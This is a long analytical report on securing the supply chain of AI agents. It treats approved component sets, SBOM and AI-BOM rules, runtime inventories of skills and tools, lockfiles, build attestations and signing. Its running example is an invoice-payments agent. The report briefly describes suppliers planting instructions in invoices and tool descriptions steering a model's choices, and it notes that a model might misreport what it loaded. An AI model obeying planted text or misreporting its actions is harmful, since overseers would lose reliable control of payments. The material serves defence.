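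Model weights closely fit the definition of parameter data, because new weights change an agent's behaviour without changing the code that runs the model. But no requirement specifies the correct value of each weight, so weights cannot meet the objective on contents. Range testing doesn't solve this, because weights can all lie within normal limits and still make a useless model. The company can instead follow EASA's method for a file that shares the program's part number. It would approve the exact weights of its document-reading model together with the software that runs them, and retest the pair whenever either changed. It can't do this for the hosted model, because it never receives its weights.

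### No loading while a payment is in preparation

The ban on loading in flight would apply to the payments agent from when the harness gives it an invoice until the agent releases or abandons the payment. During that time, the harness would block any component outside the approved set and any new version of an approved component.

The company has to decide how to handle the skill, because an agent normally opens the full instructions only partway through a task. In aviation terms, a skill on the company's disk is staged, and opening it resembles loading. The company could put all the instructions into the context at the start, which would use more tokens. Or it could treat the skill as an approved option, which the agent may open at any time because the harness has already checked its hash. The second choice keeps the ban on new material and most of the benefit of opening skills only when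 needed.

| What happens during the payment | What the agent can do under the ban |
|---|---|
| A domestic invoice matches its order | Finish the payment as usual |
| An invoice is in a foreign currency | Finish, if the approved skill includes the currency file and the session has the overseas tools |
| The accounting supplier announces a new tool list | Finish with the old list if the server still accepts it; the harness holds the new list for review |
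| An invoice uses an unfamiliar tax form that needs another skill | Stop and pass the invoice to staff |
| A delivery note is available only through a supplier's own MCP server, which is not in the set | Stop, or ask staff to fetch the note |
| The hosted model's provider flags the request | Stop, unless the company has approved the fallback model too |

The agent could still do its routine work but couldn't improvise when an invoice needs something new. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for payments, since an unfamiliar form or an unknown server is also a good reason for a person to review the invoice.

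The agent can stop much more easily than an aircraft in flight. If the company needs an urgent security fix, the harness can abandon an unreleased payment, load the fix and start again. Finding time for updates may be harder, because aircraft land regularly but an agent may process invoices day and night. The company would have to create a gap, perhaps by ending the session after every invoice. Agents working in parallel would each need their own fixed set, so that updating one did not change another halfway through a payment.

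The harness can enforce the ban only on what passes through it, so a model provider could still adjust its request router during a payment. The agent also has to read the invoice, and a dishonest supplier could write instructions into it. Aircraft software doesn't normally take instructions from sensor readings, so a rule about loading software covers more of the danger for an aircraft than for an agent.

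### Agents that need to find new tools

Some agents exist largely to find tools as they work. For example, someone who asks an agent to investigate an unfamiliar data format may not know which program can read it, and the agent may find out only after opening the file. Choosing all its tools at the start would defeat the purpose, and loading every tool that might help is unattractive because their definitions would use tokens.

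A large catalogue of pre-approved tools answers much of this objection. The company would review several hundred tools in advance and keep their descriptions outside the agent's context. During a task, the agent would search the catalogue and bring in only the tools it needed, much as a flight crew may select an approved option. One form of OpenAI's tool search already works among tools the developer has declared beforehand. Such a catalogue would probably be enough for invoices, where the needs vary but are mostly predictable.

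Approving each tool in the catalogue would not approve every combination of tools. A catalogue of 200 tools contains 19,900 pairs, and many more larger groups. The company could instead set rules for kinds of tools, such as that no session may both read outside email and draft payments. The harness would have to enforce these rules each time the agent picked a tool, based on the tools it had already used in that session.

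A catalogue cannot supply a tool that nobody anticipated, and it is little help to an agent that writes its own scripts. The company could let such an agent explore in a separate session with no access to payments. Staff could then review any useful tool the agent found and add it to the catalogue for the payments agent to use from its next session.

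## What SBOM rules require and what an agent's inventory would hold

A company that approves every component in advance may still be running one with an undiscovered flaw. When someone finds the flaw, the company needs to know quickly whether it has that component, and where. Supporters of software bills of materials (SBOMs) want suppliers to list what their products contain, so that buyers can ask questions before purchase and defenders can act after a flaw is discovered.

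This argument is stronger for agents. The volunteer who wrote the invoice skill doesn't know who uses it, and so can't warn them directly about a dangerous instruction. If the companies using it kept inventories, the volunteer could publish a notice naming the skill and the affected version, and each company could search its own inventory for a match.

### Which rules are binding

ZVEI's *Software Bill of Material*, a position paper from a German industry association, traces the first SBOM requirement to US Executive Order 14028, signed on May 12, 2021. Two months later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first minimum elements for an SBOM, which included seven data fields.

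The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for US federal agencies, followed in 2022 with memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a statement, or attestation, from software producers that they followed secure development practices, and it let agencies request an SBOM as well. In January 2026, OMB's director rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), leaving each agency to set its own requirements. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the old attestation form, and they may sign contracts that require a current SBOM on request.

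Product law imposes firmer duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, covering at least the top-level dependencies. As adopted in October 2024, the Act applies most of its duties from December 11, 2027. In a presentation, BSI (2024), Germany's federal office for information security, explained that manufacturers must maintain the SBOM, use it to manage vulnerabilities, and give it to market surveillance authorities on request, but need not publish it. A buyer who wants a copy will usually have to negotiate for one. BSI also offers manufacturers a technical guideline, TR-03183, as an early view of the kind of requirements the Act will impose, but the guideline is only a recommendation.

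In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that can connect to the internet. Since March 2023, a manufacturer seeking permission to sell one has had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software.

Neither law would require the invoice company to write an SBOM for an agent it assembled for its own use. A business that sold the same agent as a product in the EU would probably need one, while a volunteer who shares a skill for free would not.

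The two most detailed documents are voluntary and create no new requirements. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with 17 other organisations, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 guidance could help organisations meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. A buyer can also make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

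### What the 2026 minimum elements ask for

CISA's document replaced the NTIA list on July 29, 2026, and raised the number of data fields from seven to 17. Nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, the author's digital signature, its date and the tool that generated it. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationship to other components.

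Suppose the invoice company's harness uses a package that opens PDF files, and that package uses another for compression. The SBOM would list both and record that the first depends on the second. The hash would expose an altered copy that still carried the right version number. CISA defines the hash field as the hash of an executable file. An SBOM author without access to the file should mark the value as unknown.

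Another new field, the generation context, records the stage at which the author made the list. If the developers asked for "any 4.x version" of the PDF package, a list made from the source code before the build might give only that range, while one made during or after the build can name the version actually used. CISA accepts "before build", "build", "after build" and more specific entries, so an agent's inventory could state that the harness captured it at the start of a session.

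The rule on coverage changed most. In 2021 the NTIA expected only top-level dependencies, which would have included the PDF package but not the compression package. CISA now asks for every component, however deep, so that readers can draw conclusions from what an SBOM leaves out. If someone reports a flaw in the compression package and the SBOM does not list that package, the company should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect it, but a single missing entry can make that conclusion wrong.

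SBOM authors may leave gaps if they declare them, and they should distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. They should mark a component's provenance as unknown if nobody can tell who produced it. Each new version of the software needs a new SBOM, even if only a dependency has changed.

These rules suit the code around an agent better than the text that guides it. CISA lets SBOM authors exclude non-code files, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A supplier could therefore omit the invoice skill's SKILL.md and the payment tool's description and still meet the baseline. A buyer who wants them listed should ask for them explicitly.

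### Checking whether a flaw matters

A component listed in an SBOM can have a vulnerability that attackers cannot exploit in that product. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components are not exploitable in the product that contains them. A security team that investigated every match would waste most of its time.

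Suppliers can narrow the search with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a particular product. Suppose the flaw in the compression package arises only with password-protected archives. If the harness's supplier checks the harness's code and finds that it never opens such archives, the supplier can issue a VEX statement with the status "not affected". The invoice company can then wait for the next routine update.

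That reasoning is less reliable for an agent that can write or run scripts. The software supplier may be right that its own code never opens a protected archive, but the agent might open one if an invoice arrives in that form. A "not affected" statement that relies on a function going unused is valid only if the agent cannot call the function either. The invoice company should therefore check which assumptions about the agent's tools the statement relies on, and check again when the tools change.

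### Online services and AI in the general guidance

CISA applies the same 17 fields to software that customers use over a network, but acknowledges that producers may change these services so often that sending a new SBOM each time would overwhelm both them and their customers. Instead, a customer could request a snapshot through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to query another.

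The invoice company's harness could fetch the supplier's current SBOM for the accounting server at the start of each session and store this snapshot with the payment records. If the supplier later announced a flaw, staff could find the sessions that had used the affected version. They would still have to trust that the snapshot described the server that handled their requests. Vought's memorandum addresses part of this problem. Agencies that choose to require SBOMs from cloud platforms should ask for one of the runtime production environment, meaning the software actually serving customers.

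CISA adds no fields for AI. It argues that because AI is software, the general fields already reveal many components. It mentions model cards and data cards, the summaries that developers publish about models and datasets, as possible sources of more information. This is consistent with its 2023 position, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), that SBOMs should include AI models and their dependencies, including data. CISA now refers readers to the G7 document for details.

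### The G7 list for AI systems

The G7 group's 50 elements fall into seven clusters, which supplement the general SBOM fields. The table shows what each cluster could record about the payments agent.

| Cluster | Elements | Possible entries for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the inventory, when and with what tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The agent's components, and the path of data from an invoice to the accounting server |
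| Models | 13 | Each model's name, producer, version, hash, training methods and known weaknesses |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content and sensitivity of the data behind each model |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries, runtime environments and tools, with a link to any hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Access controls, defences against malicious instructions, and certifications |
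| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and uptime |

Models get the most attention, and the invoice company could complete much of the model cluster for its document-reading model, including a hash of the weights. For the hosted model, it could copy the name, version and published limitations from the provider, but would have to mark the hash as unknown. The dataset entries would depend almost entirely on what the two models' developers had disclosed.

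The list also covers data flow, and the group's examples include external services and the protocols agents use to communicate with one another. The list has no separate element for a skill, a prompt or a tool description. The company could put all three under "system components", but another company might leave them out or describe them differently. A program searching both inventories for a dangerous skill could then miss it.

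The group considered adding an element for how much an AI system decides for itself. It recognised that this could help people judge the damage from a compromise, especially with agents, but decided against a separate element. One reason was that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. As a result, an agent that drafts payments and one that releases them could have almost identical inventories.

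People who work on these inventories welcomed the guidance but saw gaps in it. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the software company Cybeats, said the guidance covered 80 to 90% of what was needed but did not deal adequately with run time. Daniel Bardenstein, the head of Manifest Cyber, worried about how easily organisations could implement it. Both have built tools that generate such inventories, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain from wider use. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025, objected to calling the elements "minimum" when none is mandatory. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he added that many of the clusters were "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations.

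Raidman's objection matters most for agents, because they open skills and find tools as they work.

### Inventories that follow a running agent

Some proposals would update the inventory as the agent works. *Inspect with AgBOM*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes an agent bill of materials that lists packages, models, capabilities, knowledge sources, memory and tools. Capabilities include other agents and MCP servers that the agent has discovered. An update is due whenever an agent, server, tool, model, memory or knowledge source appears, disappears or changes its capabilities.

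If the accounting supplier added a tool that releases payments, the AgBOM would change as soon as the harness discovered the tool, and a security team could set an alert for that event. But packages are not among the update triggers, so the AgBOM might not change if a script installed one mid-task. Skills do not have their own category. The parameters OWASP lists for a tool include its description but not a hash or an author, although the established formats that AgBOM extends can hold both. The version for CycloneDX, one of those formats, is a working draft, and OWASP is still looking for help with two others. OWASP reports no test of whether an AgBOM stays up to date with a real agent.

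Xia and colleagues propose a Runtime Skill-BOM, a record of the skills involved in one run. It lists each skill's source and version and shows whether the harness offered the skill to the model, whether the model selected it, and whether its instructions entered the context. The record also links to the permission decisions that governed the agent's actions. The harness can write this record during the run, or staff can reconstruct it later from logs if the logs use the same identifiers for runs and skills.

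Their evidence shows why such a record would be useful more than it shows that one works. They derived the idea from a review of 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers, and describe the complete Skill-BOM as combining mechanisms that existing systems provide separately. They also used documentation to rate eight systems on nine responsibilities. The six that cover supplying, loading and controlling skills were in place in 47 of 48 cases. The other three, which cover recording a run, verifying how the agent used a skill, and learning from the results, fell short in 14 of 24. The researchers tested parts of their wider design in two systems, but those tests covered permissions and the approval of revised skills, not the Skill-BOM.

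A third proposal has quantitative results, though from a different kind of work. The agentic AI bill of materials (AIBOM) of Radanliev and colleagues takes snapshots of a job's software when its container starts, after it has loaded its dependencies, and just before it writes its results. Comparing the snapshots reveals any software added partway through. The system then computes one hash over the inventory, script, settings and output, which ties the result to the software that produced it. Three program modules do this by following fixed rules, without a language model. One module is called MCP but is unrelated to the Model Context Protocol.

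The researchers ran three data-analysis jobs in R and Python, repeated them, and measured how closely the outputs, software environment and vulnerability findings matched. Their system scored 98.6%, against 87.4% for ReproZip, 73.2% for SciUnit and 61.8% for ProvStore. This combined score favours their system, because the others were not designed to assess vulnerabilities. On the software environment alone, ReproZip was much closer, matching 94.7% to their system's 100%. The gap was larger for outputs that matched byte for byte, at 96.4% to 72.1%. Their system used about 4% of processor capacity.

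*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test using a simulated research environment and a model that predicts cancer outcomes. The paper reports 98.7% reproducibility, 63% less manual oversight, and 96.2% precision in matching components to known vulnerabilities, which means about one match in 26 was wrong. Precision does not measure how many vulnerabilities the system missed.

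These jobs should give the same result whenever the data and software stay the same. A language model can word its answer differently on two identical runs, so a changed output would not prove that a component had changed. The snapshots also could not capture the internals of the hosted model or the accounting server. Comparing snapshots still carries over, and the invoice company's harness could do it for packages, skills and tool descriptions.

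### An inventory for the payments agent

Suppose the company combines these ideas in a record of one domestic invoice. The record separates what suppliers declared from what the harness observed, and lists what remains unknown.

| Component | Declared | Observed during the run | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF package | Version 4.2 and its hash | The loaded file had the same hash | How thoroughly the producer tested it |
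| Compression package | Nothing; the PDF package's SBOM omits it | Version 1.9 loaded when the harness opened the invoice | Why the SBOM omits it |
| Document-reading model | Name, version, licence and a training summary | Hash of the weights file | Most of the training data |
| Invoice skill | Version 1.3 and the author's username | Hash of the folder; SKILL.md opened, foreign-currency file not opened | The author's identity; whether the model followed every instruction |
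| Accounting server | Server name and version | Hash of the tool list; one order lookup and one drafted payment | The server's code and packages |
| Hosted model | Model ID in the company's settings | The same ID in the provider's replies | Hash of the weights; recent changes to the request router |

The harness should write the "observed" column, because the model might misreport what it loaded. A separate system should store the record, so that a malicious script cannot edit it.

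Suppose the volunteer announces that version 1.3 of the skill mishandles credit notes. The company could see from a list of installed skills that it had the faulty version, and staff might then review every payment since installation. With the run records, they could pick out the payments for which the agent had opened the skill. If the fault were in the foreign-currency file, they could exclude this domestic invoice from the review.

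This search requires the volunteer and the company to use the same identifier for the skill. Many code packages have a Package-URL, a standard identifier with the package's name and usually its version, but a folder copied from a personal website may not. CISA also accepts identifiers computed from a component's contents, such as the Software Hash Identifier. The volunteer and the company could each compute one from their own copy of the folder and get the same result, without registering the skill anywhere.

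The harness loaded the compression package even though no supplier had declared it, so either the SBOM is incomplete or something added the package without permission. Staff should find out which before the next session.

The company can use the last column as a list of questions for its suppliers. It can ask the accounting supplier for an SBOM of the server, and may get one. The hosted model's provider is unlikely to publish a hash of its weights, and even if it did, the company would have nothing to compare the hash with. In its own SBOM, the provider would have to mark that field as withheld rather than unknown, so customers would at least know that the information exists.

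### How complete SBOMs are in practice

A signed SBOM can still be incomplete. CISA's minimum elements do not include checks of accuracy or completeness, and CISA suggests that organisations use other tools to look for unlisted components.

SBOM generators can produce different inventories even for ordinary software. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a 2023 study in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that ran six generators on 26 open-source Java projects and found that they could list different dependencies for the same project. The result applies only to those projects and tool versions, and the tools may have improved since. Still, Java projects normally declare their dependencies in a standard file. Skills and tool descriptions have no equally settled convention, so inventories of agents will probably differ even more.

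Radanliev and colleagues found a similar problem. When they scanned a project's files directly, the scanner reported a vulnerability in the machine-learning library torch. When they generated an SBOM and scanned that instead, it reported none. The two scans covered different sets of packages, so a company that relied on the SBOM alone would have missed the vulnerability.

They also define a way to measure completeness, by comparing an inventory with a record of everything that loaded during a run:

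capture rate = components both listed and loaded ÷ all components loaded

If the payments agent loads 50 components and its inventory lists 45 of them, the capture rate is 90%. The five missing components might include the only one with a serious flaw, so even a high rate is not enough to conclude that an unlisted component is absent. Snapshots during the run can raise the rate. When the researchers disabled the module that recorded the environment before each job, the share of loaded components that the inventory missed (the false-negative rate) rose by 14%. Without the module that watched the job as it ran, the system missed dependencies that loaded late.

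An agent's capture rate has an uncertain denominator because the harness can count the packages, skills and tool descriptions it loads, but not the parts of a remote server. A supplier could truthfully report a 100% capture rate for everything on the customer's machine while the inventory omitted a remote component that drafts payments. Anyone publishing a capture rate should therefore state which kinds of component it counts.

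### Whether SBOMs speed up the response to flaws

Little published evidence supports the claim that matters most to defenders, that SBOMs help organisations respond faster to new vulnerabilities. CISA asserts that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster than those without, but gives no data. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, makes a similar claim about AI systems in its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), also without figures.

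An SBOM could plausibly speed up the response to a flaw, because searching a list takes less time than asking every supplier or inspecting every machine. But after finding the component, someone must still decide whether the flaw matters, then obtain, test and install a fix. If the search takes a day and the other steps take a month, making the search instantaneous shortens the response by only about 3%. The saving could be much larger for a skill, because the company can disable it as soon as it is found.

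Radanliev and colleagues report that Dependency-Track, a free program that checks SBOMs for known flaws, sent 202 million requests to one vulnerability database over 30 days in 2022. The program's creator estimated that each organisation made about 250 requests a day, which implies roughly 27,000 organisations. The monthly total later reached 270 million. These figures show that many organisations check their components automatically, but they don't measure whether those organisations fix flaws sooner.

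The same researchers believe that most of these users are software developers. They write that other organisations often don't know what to do with an SBOM when they receive one. The invoice company could have the same problem, because its accountants can't be expected to interpret a list of several hundred packages. The company would need a program that compares the list with new vulnerability notices, and a named person to handle the matches.

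### The dispute over "unproven and burdensome" accounting

Vought's memorandum mentions no figures on cost or benefit, but in it he wrote that M-22-18 imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that a uniform process had diverted agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks. M-22-18 made attestations compulsory and SBOMs optional, so his criticism applies most directly to the attestations.

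CISA responds to the complaint that SBOMs are burdensome by pointing to automation. It argues that organisations use too much software to track by hand, and that tools for producing and reading SBOMs have advanced considerably since 2021. It describes SBOMs as a necessary step that will not solve every supply-chain problem. The G7 group likewise considers an SBOM for AI insufficient unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices. The Institute for Security and Technology emphasises the need to know where an AI system's parts came from and what they depend on. Bardenstein argues, for example, that a hospital buying a medical device that contains AI must identify the AI before it can decide whether to trust it.

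The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Vought still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory, and refers them to CISA's draft of the minimum elements as an optional resource. The dispute is mainly about whether every supplier should have to complete the same paperwork. On the available evidence, the claim about response times is fairly called "unproven", although the lack of measurements does not show that SBOMs don't help.

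The work of keeping the payments agent's record depends largely on who fills it in. The harness already loads the agent's skills and tool descriptions, so it can log their hashes with little effort. Getting a complete list from the accounting supplier would take more work, and the company might reasonably insist on one only because the agent handles money.

The company could also test whether the run records help. Every few months, a manager could pick a component used in an old payment, pretend it had a serious flaw, and time two teams as they identified every affected payment. One team would use the run records and the other only the list of installed components. If the first team were no faster, the company would have good reason to simplify the records.

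## How organisations control which dependencies may be loaded

Good run records let the invoice company find every payment that a faulty skill affected, but only after the agent has prepared those payments. Supporters of dependency control want the company to approve components in advance and use software that refuses to load any others.

The argument for approving dependencies in advance is stronger for agents than for ordinary software. An agent can find a tool, load it and draft a payment within seconds, so staff have no time to review the tool during the task. Leaving the choice to the model is risky because the tool's own description can influence that choice. A company can avoid both problems by setting the rules beforehand and having the harness enforce them.

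### From request to internal copy

Developers usually need approval before they can use outside code. Fuchsia's *Third-party source code management*, a guide for contributors to a Google operating system, requires an Open Source Review Board to approve all such code before it enters the source tree.

In its main codebase, Google keeps outside code in a directory called //third_party. This rule also covers compiled programs, data and even a snippet that an engineer copied from a textbook. By that standard, the volunteer's invoice skill would count, although it is mostly prose. Google's *Document the Code and its Context* requires each package to have a file that records its version and where the code came from. *Put the Code in (the Right) //third_party* requires central review even when people who already own a group of packages want to add another.

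Every package also needs a named owner inside the company. Google's *//third_party Owners' and Users' Responsibilities* requires owners to watch for security flaws, apply fixes and use versions that the original developers still support. An owner who wants to stop must find a successor, and if nobody takes over, Google deletes the library. At the invoice company, the accountant who approved the skill might become its owner and check the volunteer's site for corrections. Under the same rule, the company would delete the skill if the accountant left without a successor, because nobody would be responsible for reading the next warning about it.

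Google's *The One Version Rule* generally allows only one version of each package, partly because a second copy doubles the upkeep. Skills are easy to copy and edit, so the company could soon have several versions of the invoice skill with different payment thresholds, and a correction to one would not reach the others.

Few companies have Google's resources, but they can adopt such controls in stages. White and Wheeler (2022), in *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F*, announced that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) had adopted the Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F), a guide to taking in open-source code safely. Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* divides the work into four levels:

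- **Level 1:** keep local copies, list all components and scan them for known flaws.
- **Level 2:** find components that no longer receive updates, and control where build systems fetch packages.
- **Level 3:** scan for malware, check hashes and provenance, and make teams use a curated feed, an internal repository with lists of permitted and forbidden packages.
- **Level 4:** rebuild the most important components from source, and be ready to write an urgent fix privately.

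A local copy of a package keeps builds working if the original disappears. In 2016 a developer removed left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript package, from npm and broke builds at many companies. Controlling where packages come from prevents a different problem, called dependency confusion. If the invoice company has a private package named `invoice-tools`, a stranger could publish a package on npm with the same name and a higher version number. A badly configured build system may choose the stranger's package because it looks newer.

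### Pins and lockfiles

Fuchsia's *External dependencies* requires developers to pin each outside dependency to a specific revision hash or package version, so that changes elsewhere can't break the build.

Developers rarely write all these pins by hand. They give a range, such as any 4.x version of the PDF package, and a package manager chooses versions that work together, including a version of the compression package that the PDF package depends on. It records these versions in a lockfile, usually with a hash for each download. Later installations use the recorded versions and fail if a download doesn't match its hash.

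Pinning a dependency to a version is weaker than pinning it to a hash. On PyPI, the main Python registry, one release can contain several files, such as builds for different operating systems. An intruder with a stolen publishing token could have added a harmful file to an old, trusted release. Willison (2026) quotes Seth Larson's announcement that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Larson knew of no case of attackers using this route. A company whose lockfile listed hashes would have rejected the file anyway.

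In agent deployments, the commands that start local MCP servers need particular care. A command that names version 2.1.0 of a server fixes the server's own code, but the package manager may still pick newer versions of its dependencies. To fix those versions too, an organisation can install the server once from a lockfile and always start that copy. The choice of version still matters, because pinning can also keep a bad version in place.

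### What a build attestation proves

Build attestations describe how a file was built, which a pin does not. Many use the in-toto format for signed claims. SLSA defines what a claim about a build should contain and how much a customer can rely on it. The table follows SLSA's *Build* levels.

| Level | What the producer supplies | What a customer can establish | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
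| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | The source and process that the producer reports | Forge the record, which is trivial |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | That nobody altered the package after the build | Tamper during the build |
| 3 | The same record from a hardened service, which isolates builds and keeps signing keys away from them | That tampering during the build would have been beyond most attackers | Put harmful code into the source |

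Two well-known attacks show the difference between the levels. In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the program. SLSA notes that a build record would have exposed the file because it did not come from the expected build. Level 3 is meant to prevent attacks like the one on SolarWinds, in which intruders got into the build process itself and inserted harmful code each time it ran.

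These checks take little effort to repeat, because engineers study a build service once and software can then verify the signature on every package the service produces.

SLSA does not assess whether developers write secure code, and for closed-source software it does not protect against a malicious producer. An attacker who gets into a legitimate release process can also obtain a valid provenance record, as happened with the TanStack packages on npm in May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*.

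A package's level doesn't extend to its dependencies either. The PDF package could reach Level 3 while the compression package had no record. Version 1.2 of the framework, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), keeps this separation and adds a Source Track for how developers change and protect their source code.

Some suppliers already provide build records. AdaCore, which maintained the Ada library that Verocel prepared for aircraft, has done so since its 26.1 release. But most open-source projects do not, according to SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a working draft. A company that required a build record from every producer could therefore load very few dependencies.

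The draft therefore calls for the organisation taking in a component to make its own signed record. According to SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, this record is meant to let others confirm which system admitted the component and which checks that system applied. SLSA's *Current activities* outlines three levels. At Level 1 the intake system records each component's identity. At Level 2 it must also verify that identity, handle indirect dependencies and sign the record. At Level 3 nobody can bypass the system, and a hostile component cannot interfere with its records. Under the draft, each organisation chooses which scans to run and which packages to forbid.

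The invoice company could use this approach for the volunteer's skill. It can sign a record of which folder it received, who read the folder and what they tested, even though it can't make the volunteer adopt a hardened build service.

### Signing with a public log

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign malicious software in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service for software, reduces this risk by using each key only briefly:

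1. The publisher's computer creates a new key pair.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to that account for about ten minutes.
4. The publisher signs the file's hash, and a public log records the signature.
5. The publisher's computer discards the private key.

The log accepts new entries, but no one can change old ones unnoticed. It arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so changing any entry changes the hash at the top. To prove that a log of *n* entries contains a particular one, the operator supplies only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

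If the volunteer finds a signature in the log that they didn't make, somebody else has probably used their account. The log helps only if the volunteer, or a program acting for them, checks it. A customer also has to know which account to expect, because an attacker can obtain a valid signature under a different one.

### Reproducible builds and waiting periods

Customers who rely on a build attestation have to trust the service that made it. Reproducible builds give them another check, because anyone who builds the same source with the same tools and instructions should get identical files. Developers first have to remove accidental differences, such as the timestamps a compiler writes into its output. If the invoice company then builds the PDF package itself and gets the same hash as the published one, any tampering must have affected both builds in the same way.

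This works poorly for models because repeating a large training run is expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the final weights. TODO Group, an association of companies' open-source offices, describes a similar limit for AI-written code. Running the same prompt twice may produce different code, so reviewers have to check the finished file and the process around it.

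With a waiting period, the package manager ignores any release newer than a minimum age, perhaps seven days. This protection depends on other people finding problems during that time. The JavaScript package manager pnpm added such a setting in 2025. If attackers publish a malicious version on Monday and researchers expose it on Wednesday, an organisation with a seven-day wait never installs it. The same rule delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

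A skill on a personal website may have no reliable publication date. The company could measure the waiting period from when it first sees a new hash, but waiting would help little if hardly anyone else used the skill.

### Refusing software without evidence

Engineers can ignore all this evidence unless a control enforces its use. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (May 2024) describes such a control for Borg, the system that runs Google's services. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) presented Binary Authorization as part of Google's current practice.

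Each service at Google has an identity that gives it access to certain data, and a policy on what may run under that identity. By default, the code must come from the company's repository, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed it, and the build must leave a signed record. Configuration goes through the same process. When someone starts a job, Borg checks the policy before issuing the certificate the job needs to contact other services. A job that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person launching it normally has permission.

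Google rechecks running jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed since they started. In an emergency, an engineer can override a refusal by giving a written reason. The system then saves a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team.

The system has gaps that matter for agents. Google often cannot apply the same review to every change outside developers make to their projects. It also uses other controls for some machine-learning code that changes too often for a person to review each version before deployment.

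Google found the system easier to introduce because most teams already shared the same tools for storing, reviewing, building and deploying code. Other organisations can buy or build a narrower version. Google Cloud sells a service that checks for signed approvals of a container image's exact hash, blocks the image if one is missing, and logs the reason. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ Closing the Supply Chain Gap in Kubernetes* explains that the company added its own check to Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, because Kubernetes does not by default verify who signed an image or how it was built.

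The invoice company could adopt Borg's certificate step. The company's harness would give the agent access to the accounting server only after every component had passed its checks, so an unapproved skill could not reach the payment tools.

### What exists for agents

Publishers can now sign model files much as they sign packages. In 2025 an OpenSSF working group released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool. It hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either through Sigstore or with the publisher's own key. If the publisher of the document-reading model uses the tool, the invoice company can confirm that its copy is complete and unaltered. The signature does not show that the training data was sound.

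For tools, the MCP project opened a preview of an official registry in September 2025, which lists servers but does not store their code. A publisher must log in to the GitHub account "alice" to use a name beginning `io.github.alice`, and must prove control of a web domain to use a name based on it. If the server comes as a package on npm or PyPI, the package must contain the server's registry name, which prevents a stranger from claiming somebody else's package. A listing therefore shows that the publisher controls the name. The registry leaves security scans to the package registries and to other catalogues that reuse its list.

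Skills often come in plugins. In the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, a plugin can combine skills with MCP server settings and with hooks, which are programs that run at set points in the agent's work. Anyone who approves a plugin therefore needs to read everything in it.

Xia and colleagues rated eight agent systems. Seven had a documented way to install or update skills deliberately, but in six of the seven this depended on using a particular channel, such as one with review, pinned versions or a confirmation prompt. Some systems also have a gate between installing a skill and letting the agent select it. Codex has a switch for each skill, and Hermes Agent checks whether the user trusts the project. This gate has to come before the agent sees the skill's description, because the description alone can influence the agent's choice.

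Reviewers also have to know which agent will use the skill. The `allowed-tools` field can pre-approve commands in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, so the agent runs them without asking. When the researchers tried the same field in Deep Agents, it had no effect on permissions.

An agent card is a file that describes an agent to other agents. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out that a company may verify an agent's running program and still miss that an attacker has replaced the agent's card with one containing harmful tool definitions. Red Hat proposes tying the card to the build process that produced it.

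By early 2026, organisations could also set central rules for the agents their staff used. The table compares products from four companies, including Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub.

| Product | What an administrator can restrict | How the rule recognises an MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | MCP servers and plugin marketplaces | Name, launch command or web address |
| OpenAI's Codex | MCP servers | Name together with launch command or web address |
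| Google's Gemini CLI | MCP servers | Name, for which the administrator can also fix the command or address |
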